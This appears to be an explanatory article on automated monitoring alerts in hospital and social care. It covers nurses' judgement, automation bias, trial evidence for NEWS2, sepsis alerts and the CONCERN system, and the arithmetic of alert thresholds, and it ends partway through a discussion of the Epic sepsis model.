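# Automated monitoring alerts, professional judgement and over-reliance in care

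## What monitoring alerts do and how they can displace judgement

An automated monitoring alert is a message from a device or computer program that a person in care may need attention. In hospitals, alerts come from bedside monitors and from software that runs over electronic records. In care homes and people's own houses, they come from bed mats, door contacts, microphones, cameras and wearable devices. A nurse, care worker or other member of staff receives the alert and decides what to do. That decision calls on professional judgement, which alerts can inform but can also replace. In exercising this judgement, a trained worker notices, interprets and decides for themselves, often using knowledge that no sensor collects, such as how a resident usually walks or what she was like at breakfast.

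*Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes two hospital scenes. In the first, a ward nurse gets her third alert of the night for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All three patients seem stable when she examines them. After dozens of false alerts in recent weeks, she now dismisses them by reflex, and sooner or later she will dismiss a true one. In the second, a newly qualified nurse sees a patient getting slightly worse but delays telling anyone because the system "did not flag anything".

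These are illustrations, not case reports, but both kinds of nurse seem to exist, even within the same hospital. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. About 27% tended to over-trust AI alerts, 32% resisted them, and 41% had balanced trust. The study relied on what nurses said they intended to do and did not observe their behaviour.

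### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is the fixed-limit alarm on a bedside device. It sounds when a single measurement crosses a set limit, for example when oxygen saturation falls below 90%. Either a failing lung or a loose finger clip will set it off.

A points-based early warning score combines several measurements into one number that indicates the risk of deterioration. NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2017, gives up to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and adds 2 for a patient on extra oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review. A patient might have a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a pulse of 96 (1), a temperature of 38.2 °C (1), and normal blood pressure and alertness (0). She would score 5, even though none of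 these readings would set off a bedside alarm with ordinary limits.

Developers train a prediction model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model uses a current patient's data to estimate a probability, such as that of sepsis within the next few hours, and an alert goes out when the probability passes a threshold. The model may use dozens of inputs, and a nurse cannot redo the calculation on paper as she can with NEWS2. Some inputs may reflect a colleague's judgement, such as an order for a blood culture, which a doctor places when she already suspects an infection.

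Room and home sensors mostly register behaviour, such as movement, sound, a door opening or a shape on the floor in a video image. "Out of bed at 3 a.m." is dangerous for one resident and routine for another, so interpreting these messages depends heavily on someone who knows the person. In home care, the worker who receives the message may be miles away and unable to check in person.

Staff do not always know which kind of system produced a message, and their education may not have covered any of these systems. In *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, Hartin and Baretta (2026) reviewed 119 papers on generative AI in nurse education and found no explicit acknowledgement that sepsis alerts and fall-risk algorithms already shape frontline decisions.

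### From sensor to response

The alert for the patient who scored 5 starts when a healthcare assistant counts her breaths and clips a sensor to her finger. Software converts the readings into points, compares the total with the threshold and sends a message to the nurse's phone. The nurse reads it in the middle of other work and responds by going to the bedside, repeating the readings, calling a doctor or dismissing the message.

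People use judgement well before an alert is sent. An assistant who thinks the patient looks unwell can take a set of readings without waiting until six o'clock. Someone must also assess her consciousness. New confusion would add 3 points and bring her total to 8, above the NEWS2 emergency response threshold of 7, but only a person who knows what she was like yesterday can tell that the confusion is new. The threshold itself reflects a judgement that a committee made in advance about patients in general. The software then calculates the score and sends the alert without any further human judgement. The nurse who receives it decides what to do, and can see this particular patient and may know things about her that are not in any record.

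Every check by the system has one of four outcomes. A true alert is a message about someone who needs attention, and a false alert is a message about someone who does not. A missed event is a real deterioration or fall that triggers no message, and correct silence is the absence of a message when nothing is wrong. Three measures summarise how often these outcomes occur. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, specificity is the share of non-events that do not, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. When the event is rare, most alerts can be false even if sensitivity and specificity are high.

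Staff learn a good deal about false alerts from everyday work on a ward, but very little about missed events. A nurse who walks to the bedside often discovers within minutes that an alert was false. When the system misses an event, there is no alert to check, so she may find out hours later or never connect the event with the system. This difference may partly explain why both of Limongi's nurses behave as they do.

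### What judgement consists of

The standard account of judgement in nursing comes from *Thinking Like a Nurse* (Tanner, 2006), a review of nearly 200 studies. In its four-step model, as summarised in *Extending Tanner's framework*, nurses notice a change in a patient's situation, interpret what it means, decide how to respond, and reflect on the outcome. The steps are not a strict sequence. Obstetric nurses in *Uncovering the tacit* often noticed, interpreted and responded all at once.

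Two of Tanner's conclusions matter most for alerts. The first is that nurses' judgements depend more on what they bring to the situation than on the objective data about it, and the second is that sound judgement rests partly on knowing the patient and her usual pattern of responses. The first conclusion describes what influences judgements and doesn't show that they are accurate. One nurse in *Uncovering the tacit* had once handled a severe haemorrhage after a birth, and now orders a blood test whenever a patient feels slight discomfort. The experience made her more watchful, but it probably also leads her to test women who are fine. An alert that uses the same data every time can correct for this influence of past experience.

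Alerts most clearly help staff with noticing. A nurse in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described an early warning system that tracks vital signs and immediately notifies staff of abnormal data. Nurses in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* described monitor and infusion-pump alerts as reminders to step in before complications develop. These are perceptions, and neither account measures whether the nurses would have noticed without the alerts. Noticing also involves more than a score can include. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use of a National Early Warning Score*, which applies Tanner's steps to deteriorating patients, puts vital signs and the score under noticing, alongside "soft signs" and the patient's own report of a change. If staff come to rely on the score alone, they overlook the soft signs and the patient's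 report.

The wording of an alert affects how much interpretation it supplies. "Heart rate 128" leaves the nurse to work out the meaning, whereas "High risk of sepsis" supplies an interpretation that she has to set aside before she can adopt another. Limongi proposes that alerts show why they fired, which variables were involved and how uncertain the result is, so that the nurse has something to agree or disagree with. Alerts usually affect the response through a protocol that ties a score to an action, such as calling a doctor at 5 points. This can help a junior nurse who would otherwise hesitate to escalate, that is, to pass a concern to someone with more skill or authority within a set time. It can also let her make the call without having formed a view of the patient.

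People tend to forget the reflection step. Tanner found that a breakdown in judgement often triggers reflection, and that reflection is critical for developing clinical knowledge. A nurse who acts on a wrong alert without judging for herself has no breakdown in her own judgement to learn from. If this happens often enough, it is likely to lead to deskilling, where someone loses a skill or never develops it because a system performs it.

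Alerts can still be part of nursing judgement. According to *Bridging Theory and Practice in Emergency Nursing*, a 2022 update of the model includes continuous surveillance for early deterioration, with decision-support systems as an aid.

### Too much reliance and too little

The basic terms for these failures are older than AI in care. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong or leaving it a task that people should still do. Disuse is under-reliance, which means neglecting a system or overruling it when it is right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each from outside care. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected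 automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the event is when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses. They used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects human performance. Workers are then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. An example would be a care home that installs bed sensors and cuts its night rounds without asking what staff used to notice on them.

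*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies on a ward. A care worker may distrust a fall sensor and still rely on it because she has eleven other residents to see to.

Over-reliance can come from automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which someone takes a wrong action because the system recommended it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because there was no alert. Complacency is reduced checking of what an automated system is trusted to watch. Limongi's newly qualified nurse checked and saw the change, so she was not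 complacent in this sense, but she gave the absence of an alert more weight than what she had seen.

People can also depend on an alert in two separate ways. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define "compliance" as the tendency to take the action an alert cues, and "reliance" as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. "Trust in silence" is a clearer name for the second, since "reliance" has a wider everyday meaning. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the same habit "AI Omission Trust", where clinicians treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance.

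In theory, false alerts should weaken only people's compliance with alerts, and missed events should weaken only their trust that silence means nothing is wrong. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in a laboratory. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they monitored a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some worked without an aid, some with a perfect one, and some with an aid that was wrong in 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another, and the students knew beforehand which kind to expect.

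Misses lowered trust only in the aid's silence, as predicted, but false alarms lowered trust in both its silence and its alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even while no alarm was sounding, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. They did so even though this aid never missed a failure, so its silence was safe to trust. They were also worse at telling failures from normal running than students with no aid at all (2.04 against 3.03 on a standard measure of detection). Students at a screen work in very different conditions from care staff on a night shift, and few systems in care would come with so clear a warning about their errors. Still, the experiment suggests that false alerts may draw attention away from other work, as well as taking time to dismiss.

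*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews empirical studies on automated and decision-support systems. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and that the two problems overlap, although researchers had mostly treated them as separate. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and they found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

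On this account, relying on a monitor is a sensible way to divide limited attention, not carelessness. A nurse with a dozen patients has to watch some of them less closely, and it is reasonable to choose a patient whose monitor has been right all week. If she double-checked every quiet monitor, she would neglect someone who has no monitor. Patients are at risk when the system misses an event and nobody else is watching.

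### Support and replacement as observable behaviour

Reliance is behaviour, so what staff do should show whether alerts are supporting their judgement or replacing it. The table lists what an observer would see after each of the four outcomes.

| Outcome | The alert system supports judgement | The alert system replaces judgement |
|---|---|---|
| True alert | The worker examines the person and acts on the alert and the examination together | The worker carries out the protocol without examining the person |
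| False alert | The worker examines the person, finds no danger and overrides the alert | The worker treats or transfers the person on the alert alone |
| Missed event | The worker notices the change and escalates despite the silence | The worker sees a change and waits for an alert, or has stopped looking |
| Correct silence | Rounds and conversations go on as before | Rounds become rarer because the system is quiet |

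When the system correctly raises an alert or correctly gives none, the person in care may fare equally well whether staff use their own judgement or defer to the system. A service can therefore have good results for months while its staff have stopped using their own judgement, and no one could tell this from the outcomes. The difference affects the patient only when the system is wrong, so the most informative studies record how staff respond to false alerts and missed events.

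Under-reliance needs its own test, because an override (a decision by staff not to follow an alert) may reflect careful judgement or none. If one nurse examines her patient and disagrees with a sepsis alert, and another dismisses the alert without seeing the patient, a system log that counts overrides will show two identical entries. To tell them apart, an observer has to know whether anyone went to the bedside between the alert and the override.

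## Deciding whether to install a system: what trials show about outcomes

Managers usually hope that an alert system will prevent deaths, falls or emergency admissions, but the evidence that alerts do this is limited. Randomised trials in hospitals have not established whether alerts save lives, although one large trial reported about a third fewer deaths. Evaluators in England have had to rely mostly on interviews to assess sensors in care homes and private houses.

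### Randomised trials in hospitals

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined the randomised trials of monitoring systems used outside intensive care. They compared rule-based surveillance (software that applies fixed criteria or a points score), predictive models, and continuous monitoring (a device that measures vital signs all or nearly all the time). No trial had tested any of these against another, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments indirectly through something the trials have in common, here standard care. Of the 28 trials they found, 9 met their strict definition of digital surveillance, and 6 supplied figures for each main outcome.

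In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than under standard care. The 95% credible interval, in brackets, has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions.

| System, compared with standard care | Death in hospital or within 30 days | Unplanned transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based surveillance | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
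| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Every interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm. For predictive models, the true effect could be anything from 39% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in all of these comparisons, but they warned against concluding that the systems don't work, because the trials were too small to tell. They calculated that detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths from continuous monitoring would take 8,262 participants. The continuous monitoring trials they could combine had 927.

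Staff judgement also affected the trials. In one test of a predictive display, clinicians tended to move patients they thought were sicker into the beds where the display was switched on, so the patients with the display were no longer similar to those without it.

Transfers to intensive care are harder to interpret than deaths. A fall in transfers may mean that fewer patients deteriorated, or that staff escalated care for too few of those who did.

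### Before-and-after studies of NEWS and sepsis alerts

Reviews that include weaker designs give more favourable figures. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, looked for every study that compared patients' outcomes with and without NEWS or its successor, NEWS2. They combined 11 studies and found lower odds of death in hospital when the score was used (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). They rated this evidence as low certainty. Intensive care admissions may also have fallen, but the confidence interval included no effect (0.63, 0.36 to 1.09).

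The review covers 20 studies, of which only one, from Belgium, was a randomised trial. Seventeen compared a hospital or ward before and after it introduced the score, with no comparison group. This design cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as those in staffing, treatments and the mix of patients. All 20 studies took place in hospitals, so they are a poor guide to the effect of NEWS2 in care homes. NHS England already requires acute hospitals to use NEWS2, so managers there are deciding what to add to it.

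Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, reviewed 22 studies with 19,580 patients. Across the 18 studies that reported deaths, alerts were associated with a lower risk of dying (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). If 15 in 100 patients would die without alerts, this ratio would mean about 12 in 100 dying with them. Patients also tended to get antibiotics sooner when alerts were used. Kim and colleagues judged 16 of the studies to be at low risk of bias, but only one of the 22 was randomised.

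A sepsis alert can also change who gets the diagnosis. This matters because several of these studies selected patients by their final diagnosis. Suppose a department diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 15 die. It then installs an alert, and the next year doctors also diagnose sepsis in 20 milder cases that they would previously have called something else. If all 20 survive, mortality falls from 15% to 12.5%, a risk ratio of 0.83, even though the alert saved no one. Nobody knows how much of the pooled effect arose this way, but it could be a good part of it.

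Randomised trials have not confirmed the benefit in emergency departments. Yin and colleagues could combine only two randomised trials that measured the time from arrival or triage to antibiotics, one of which was the trial that Kim and colleagues had included. The average time was 11% shorter with alerts, but the interval ran from 49% shorter to 56% longer. One of the two systems also notified a pharmacist, which may account for some of the reduction.

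SCREEN was a large trial of sepsis alerts on ordinary wards. According to Critical Care Reviews, wards in five Saudi hospitals began without visible alerts and switched to them in stages between 2019 and 2021. Because some wards had alerts while others did not yet have them, researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN's count of deaths up to 90 days, their estimate for rule-based surveillance became more precise, at 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41), but still did not establish a benefit.

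### The CONCERN trial

The large fall in deaths comes from CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University and Mass General Brigham. It looks for signs that a nurse is worried, whereas most systems look for abnormal vital signs.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that counts 15 kinds of entry in the patient's record over the past 12 hours. These include measurements of each vital sign, comments beside them, medicines given "as needed", scheduled medicines that the nurse withheld, and nursing notes. The model counts entries made at unusual times separately. It also searches the notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern.

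Suppose a patient's readings are due at 10 pm and 6 am. Her nurse is uneasy, so he checks her pulse and oxygen at 2 am, writes a comment beside the oxygen reading, and holds back a blood-pressure tablet. If the readings are normal, her NEWS2 score stays low, but CONCERN's estimate of her risk is likely to rise because nurses do these things more often for patients who later deteriorate. Comments on oxygen were an especially strong signal. Nurses told the researchers that they use these comments to tell doctors when a patient needs more and more oxygen to keep a normal reading.

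In past records, patients with a high CONCERN score had about 13 times the hazard (the risk at any given moment) of a bad outcome as patients with a low score (hazard ratio 13.3, 95% confidence interval 11.0 to 16.1). A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high NEWS score 6 hours before. Some of this accuracy is circular, because the bad outcomes included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, and a worried nurse is likely both to write more and to call for help.

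*Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports that the trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022 in four American hospitals and included 60,893 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the score and 37 to provide usual care. They excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders, which helps explain why deaths were rare in both groups.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) set out the plan in advance in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. Nurses and doctors on the CONCERN units would see each patient's score as a green, yellow or red icon beside the name on their usual patient list, and could click on it to see the reasons. The designers aimed for 2–3% of patients to have a red icon and 20–25% a yellow one. Staff would get about 30 minutes of training, plus posters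 and pocket cards. Staff on the other units would not see the score.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on the CONCERN units, against 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. With groups of this size, these percentages correspond to roughly 180 and 265 deaths. Treating each patient as independent gives a risk ratio of about 0.58 (a 42% lower risk of death), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.70. The true interval must be wider, because patients on the same unit share staff and routines. The trial's main result, which adjusts for differences between the groups, is a slightly smaller reduction of 35.6%.

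Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But this is a single trial by the system's own developers, and with 37 units in each group, one group could have started with better staffing or healthier patients in ways the adjustment missed. Rossetti, who led the trial, is also a named inventor on a US patent application related to CONCERN, which she discloses in her slides. This doesn't justify dismissing the trial, but it is a reason to want an independent team to repeat it. Yin and colleagues also left the result out of their main estimates, because the trial included intensive care units and they could not get a separate figure for ordinary wards.

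The other outcomes are less clear than the deaths:

- Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Sepsis was not among the primary or secondary outcomes in the protocol.
- Columbia also reports that patients on CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. The protocol listed unplanned transfers as something the system should reduce. Rossetti now presents the transfers as timely, which is plausible given the fall in deaths, but it is an interpretation made after the result.
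- Columbia gives the reduction in hospital stay as more than half a day, and Rossetti's 2026 slides repeat this. Yin and colleagues cite a correction to the trial, which puts the adjusted ratio at 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), or 4% shorter. On the six-day average stay that the protocol assumed, this is about six hours.

Rossetti also analyses why the system might work, using data from 54 patients whose score rose in the 48 hours before an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Each hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death. If the delay itself caused this, waiting ten hours would multiply the odds by nearly twelve, which is hard to believe. Patients who were transferred late probably differed in other ways from those transferred early.

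### What happens to CONCERN if nurses watch less

CONCERN relies on nurses' watchfulness, so over-reliance could make the score itself less reliable. If an uneasy nurse trusts the score and sees a green icon at two in the morning, she may decide not to disturb the patient. She then takes no extra readings and writes no comment, so the model has nothing new to count. The icon stays green, which seems to confirm her decision. NEWS2 also depends on someone taking readings, but it would score any abnormal values in the next scheduled set. CONCERN mainly counts entries and gives little weight to their values, so a routine set at six might not change the score unless the nurse reacted to what she found.

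The opposite could also happen. A yellow icon might lead nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra entries they made would keep the icon yellow after the patient had recovered.

The fall in deaths on the CONCERN units offers some reassurance, because it probably would not have happened if trust in green icons had quickly led staff to stop making useful entries in the records. But habits may take longer to change than the trial lasted. *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward* reports what seems to be a similar change with a different technology. Nurses were mostly enthusiastic about continuous monitoring, but they noticed changes less when vital signs were always on view than when they had worked out a score three times a day. Some looked only at the numbers instead of attending to the patient.

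Rossetti's slides also report that when hospitals relaxed their record-keeping rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses kept up essential entries, such as vital signs, and dropped routine ones, such as confirming that a patient was wearing an identity band. This suggests that nurses keep making the entries they find useful, at least when the pressure comes from workload. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if they came to believe that software was watching patients for them.

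The charting data can also change even when nurses watch patients just as closely. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that charting varies between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter readings late. Rossetti expects AI to force new ways of documenting care. If a wearable device files a pulse reading every five minutes, the number of readings is no longer a sign of whether anyone was worried.

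Researchers could test for this loop by counting the extra entries nurses make for patients with green icons and comparing them with entries for similar patients on units where the score is calculated but not shown. A steady decline in extra entries on the units with visible scores would be a sign of trouble well before any rise in deaths.

### Sensors in social care

Outcome evidence is much weaker outside hospitals. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), from the DECIDE partnership between the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, evaluated sensors in people's homes in three English council areas. The sensors track movement and the use of doors, fridges, beds and electrical sockets, and the software looks for changes in a person's routine. The evaluators interviewed 51 staff and others involved in the services, 16 family carers and 3 people who lived with the sensors.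 Interviewees described greater independence, reassurance for families and better-informed assessments of need, but the evaluators found little evidence to confirm these benefits.

The evaluators had planned to compare costs with outcomes, but could not get the data. None of the councils routinely recorded quality of life. One had records for 491 people with sensors and 5,908 without, but could not share data on their health outcomes, and the supplier did not have a full history of the devices each person had received. Another council's records did not distinguish home sensors from simpler devices such as fall detectors. The evaluators then tried a questionnaire, which 18 people answered in the first round and 12 in the second. The responses were too few and too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

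Earlier research had the same gap. DECIDE's review of the literature up to July 2024 found no studies that used figures on long-term outcomes to evaluate these systems, according to the summary in *The future of social care*, from the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences.

*New and emerging technology for adult social care* (Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why the benefits are hard to find. The study, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, used interviews with care organisations, carers, developers and regulators. Organisations expected sensors to prevent illness, assess needs, support independence, reassure families and save money, but they struggled to collect the data the sensors needed. Staff were trained to use the system, but many could not interpret the information it produced. Their services also mostly responded to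 crises, so acting on a hint that someone was slowly getting worse did not fit easily into anyone's job.

Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes nine care homes that joined the pilot in 2024, seven of which completed the installation. Each chose one of four products. The evaluators compared ambulance call-outs from April 2021 to December 2024 at these seven homes with those at the rest of the 183 care homes in their records. Call-outs for falls went down in the pilot homes, but they were already going down across the county, partly because the ambulance service was handling more calls by telephone. The evaluators concluded that any effect of the sensors was modest at best.

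Results also differed between homes. Among those using the same ceiling-mounted system, three homes had one fall each while it was running and another had none. Staff there described timely alerts and a better understanding of what residents did at night. In other homes, televisions and radios set off the sensors, and false alerts and missed falls reduced staff's trust. Homes with good training and a responsive supplier did better. This is consistent with the idea that support matters as much as the product, but with seven homes, four products and usually one member of staff giving feedback per home, the evaluators could not separate the effects of the two.

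### The claim that falls fell by 84%

Official guidance highlights a much larger effect. In September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) linked to a case study on the Digital Care Hub website. According to its title, an AI technology cut falls by 84% at Hartland House Care Home. The technology is the Nobi Smart Lamp, which uses an optical sensor, and the guidance describes the case study as about the home's experience of the product. The guidance does not state how many falls there were, over what period, who counted them or what happened in similar homes without the lamp.

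Without those details, the 84% figure is not an estimate of the lamp's effect on falls. It could mean a drop from 100 falls to 16, or from 19 to 3. Even the larger drop could have causes other than the lamp. A resident who falls ten times in a month may move to hospital, which would lower the home's count. A home may also buy the system after a few unusually bad months, when falls would probably decrease anyway. Cornwall's evaluators could also have reported an impressive reduction if they had looked only at their seven homes.

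The guidance also tells providers that such a system "has the capability to think independently", much like a human. A manager who believes this might reasonably expect the system to notice what a care worker would, but no outcome figure in the guidance supports that expectation.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a fairer comparison, an American study of 218 nursing homes that all used the same electronic records system. In 94 of them the system included an AI feature, and researchers compared how the quality of care changed in the two groups over 11 quarters. The homes were not randomised, but because the study compared changes, a trend shared by all the homes would not have counted as an effect of the AI.

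### Why better outcomes need not mean better judgement

Even a convincing fall in deaths would not show whether alerts had supported staff's judgement or replaced it. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate on a hospital's wards in a year, and nurses notice 60 of them in time. The hospital then installs a system that flags 80 of the 100. If nurses keep watching as before and notice 60% of the 20 unflagged patients, staff will catch 92. If nurses stop watching and wait for alerts, staff will catch 80. A trial would show an improvement in either case.

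The difference matters if the system gets worse. If it flagged only 50 of the 100, nurses who still watch would bring the total to 80, but nurses who wait for alerts would catch only those 50, fewer than before the hospital bought the system. Systems do get worse, and *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US veterans' health service whose positive predictive value declined over time.

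Most trials also test several changes at once. In the Belgian trial that Scott and colleagues included, hospitals introduced NEWS together with a standard way of reporting concerns to doctors, and ward nurses had four hours of training in observation and communication. If patients do better under such a package, the death rate won't show whether the nurses are noticing more, the score is prompting calls they would not have made, or doctors are taking their calls more seriously. Researchers could separate the effects by giving some wards the alert, some the training, some both and some neither, but this takes many more wards.

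A cheaper way to test a system is to run it for every patient but hide the alerts for a control group. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, an algorithm ran for 571 patients at an American hospital, but the emergency response team received alerts for only some of them. The proportion of patients transferred to intensive care was almost the same with alerts (17.8%) as without (18.2%). This design isolates the effect of sending the alert, but it doesn't show how the alert affects the ward nurse's judgement. To learn that, researchers have to record what staff do. Yin and colleagues recommend measuring the time to a bedside assessment, the reasons for not responding, and how often an alert changes a decision.

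### Questions for a supplier

Suppliers usually have figures for how well their systems predicted events in past records, but a buyer needs to know what happened to people after staff began using the system, and what the service would have to provide to get the same result.

- In which study did people fare better than a comparison group, and how many deaths or falls were there in each group? Percentages without counts, as in the 84% claim, are not enough.
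- Who ran the study, who paid for it, and do any of the researchers hold a patent or other financial interest?
- Is the version on sale the one that the researchers tested? The CONCERN protocol describes a logistic regression model, chosen partly because clinicians wanted to understand its reasoning, whereas Rossetti's 2026 slides describe a more complex kind of model.
- What else did the study sites introduce, such as training, extra staff or a response team, and did the comparison group get any of it?
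- How many alerts will each member of staff receive on a normal shift, and how many of them will be true?
- Which inputs depend on what staff choose to do or record, and how does the system treat a missing entry? Rossetti gives the example of a nurse who holds back insulin because the patient's meal is late. Software that takes this for a missed dose could recommend giving it, with dangerous results.
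- How has accuracy changed at sites that have used the system for more than a year, and who will check it after installation?
- Which sites stopped using it, and can the buyer speak to them? A care home should also ask for a test in its own building, with the televisions on.
- Will the contract give the service full records of alerts, devices and costs, and time to count falls or emergencies before the system is switched on? The DECIDE evaluators could not work out value for money without such records.
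- At existing sites, how often do staff find a person in danger when the system has given no alert, and is that number going down?

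## Setting the threshold: false alerts, missed events and alarm fatigue

The threshold strongly affects how many alerts staff receive on a shift and how many of those are true. If a higher score means more danger, lowering the threshold catches more real events but also sends more false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. A better model misses fewer events for the same number of false alerts, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

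### The arithmetic of rare events

Four measures describe how a system performs at a given threshold:

- Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed events)
- Specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alerts)
- Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)
- Negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + missed events)

Suppliers tend to quote sensitivity (how often the system alerts when something is wrong) and specificity (how often it doesn't alert when nothing is wrong). A care worker knows whether there has been an alert and needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong, which she can get from the positive and negative predictive values.

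In an invented example, a care home with 40 residents runs a night-time system for 25 nights, or 1,000 resident-nights. On 20 of these, a resident has a real event, such as a fall or sudden illness. At the middle threshold, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, so the system gives 16 true alerts and misses 4 events. It also gives 98 false alerts on the other 980 resident-nights. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are true. The table also shows what might happen if the home set the threshold one step lower or higher.

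| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed events | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 8.4% | 99.7% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14.0% | 99.5% |
| Higher | 70% | 95% | 14 | 49 | 6 | 22.2% | 99.4% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting detects 2 more events but adds 98 false alerts, or 49 for each extra event. Raising it from the middle setting removes 49 false alerts but misses 2 more events. Night staff would get roughly eight false alerts a night at the lowest setting, four at the middle and two at the highest.

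The negative predictive value barely changes, because events are rare. A system that never sent an alert would have a negative predictive value of 98% in this home, so a supplier's figure of 99% is much less impressive than it sounds. The positive predictive value depends strongly on how common events are. If the same system ran in a home with 10 events instead of 20, it would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only 7.5% of its alerts would be true.

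These figures do not determine which row is best. Ugarov et al. (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that there is no guidance on the best threshold beyond an assumption that people weigh false alerts and missed events equally. Here, that assumption leads to the absurd result that switching the system off, with 20 errors in total, is better than using the middle setting, with 102, or the higher one, with 55. A manager who prefers the middle setting to the higher one is accepting about 25 extra false alerts for each extra event found, and it would be better to discuss that number openly than to leave it hidden in a default. A false alert may send staff on a few minutes' walk, wake a resident, and take attention from someone else who needed it.

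### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic records software, has the same problem on a much larger scale. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Most of these patients received antibiotics promptly anyway, but 183 did not, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

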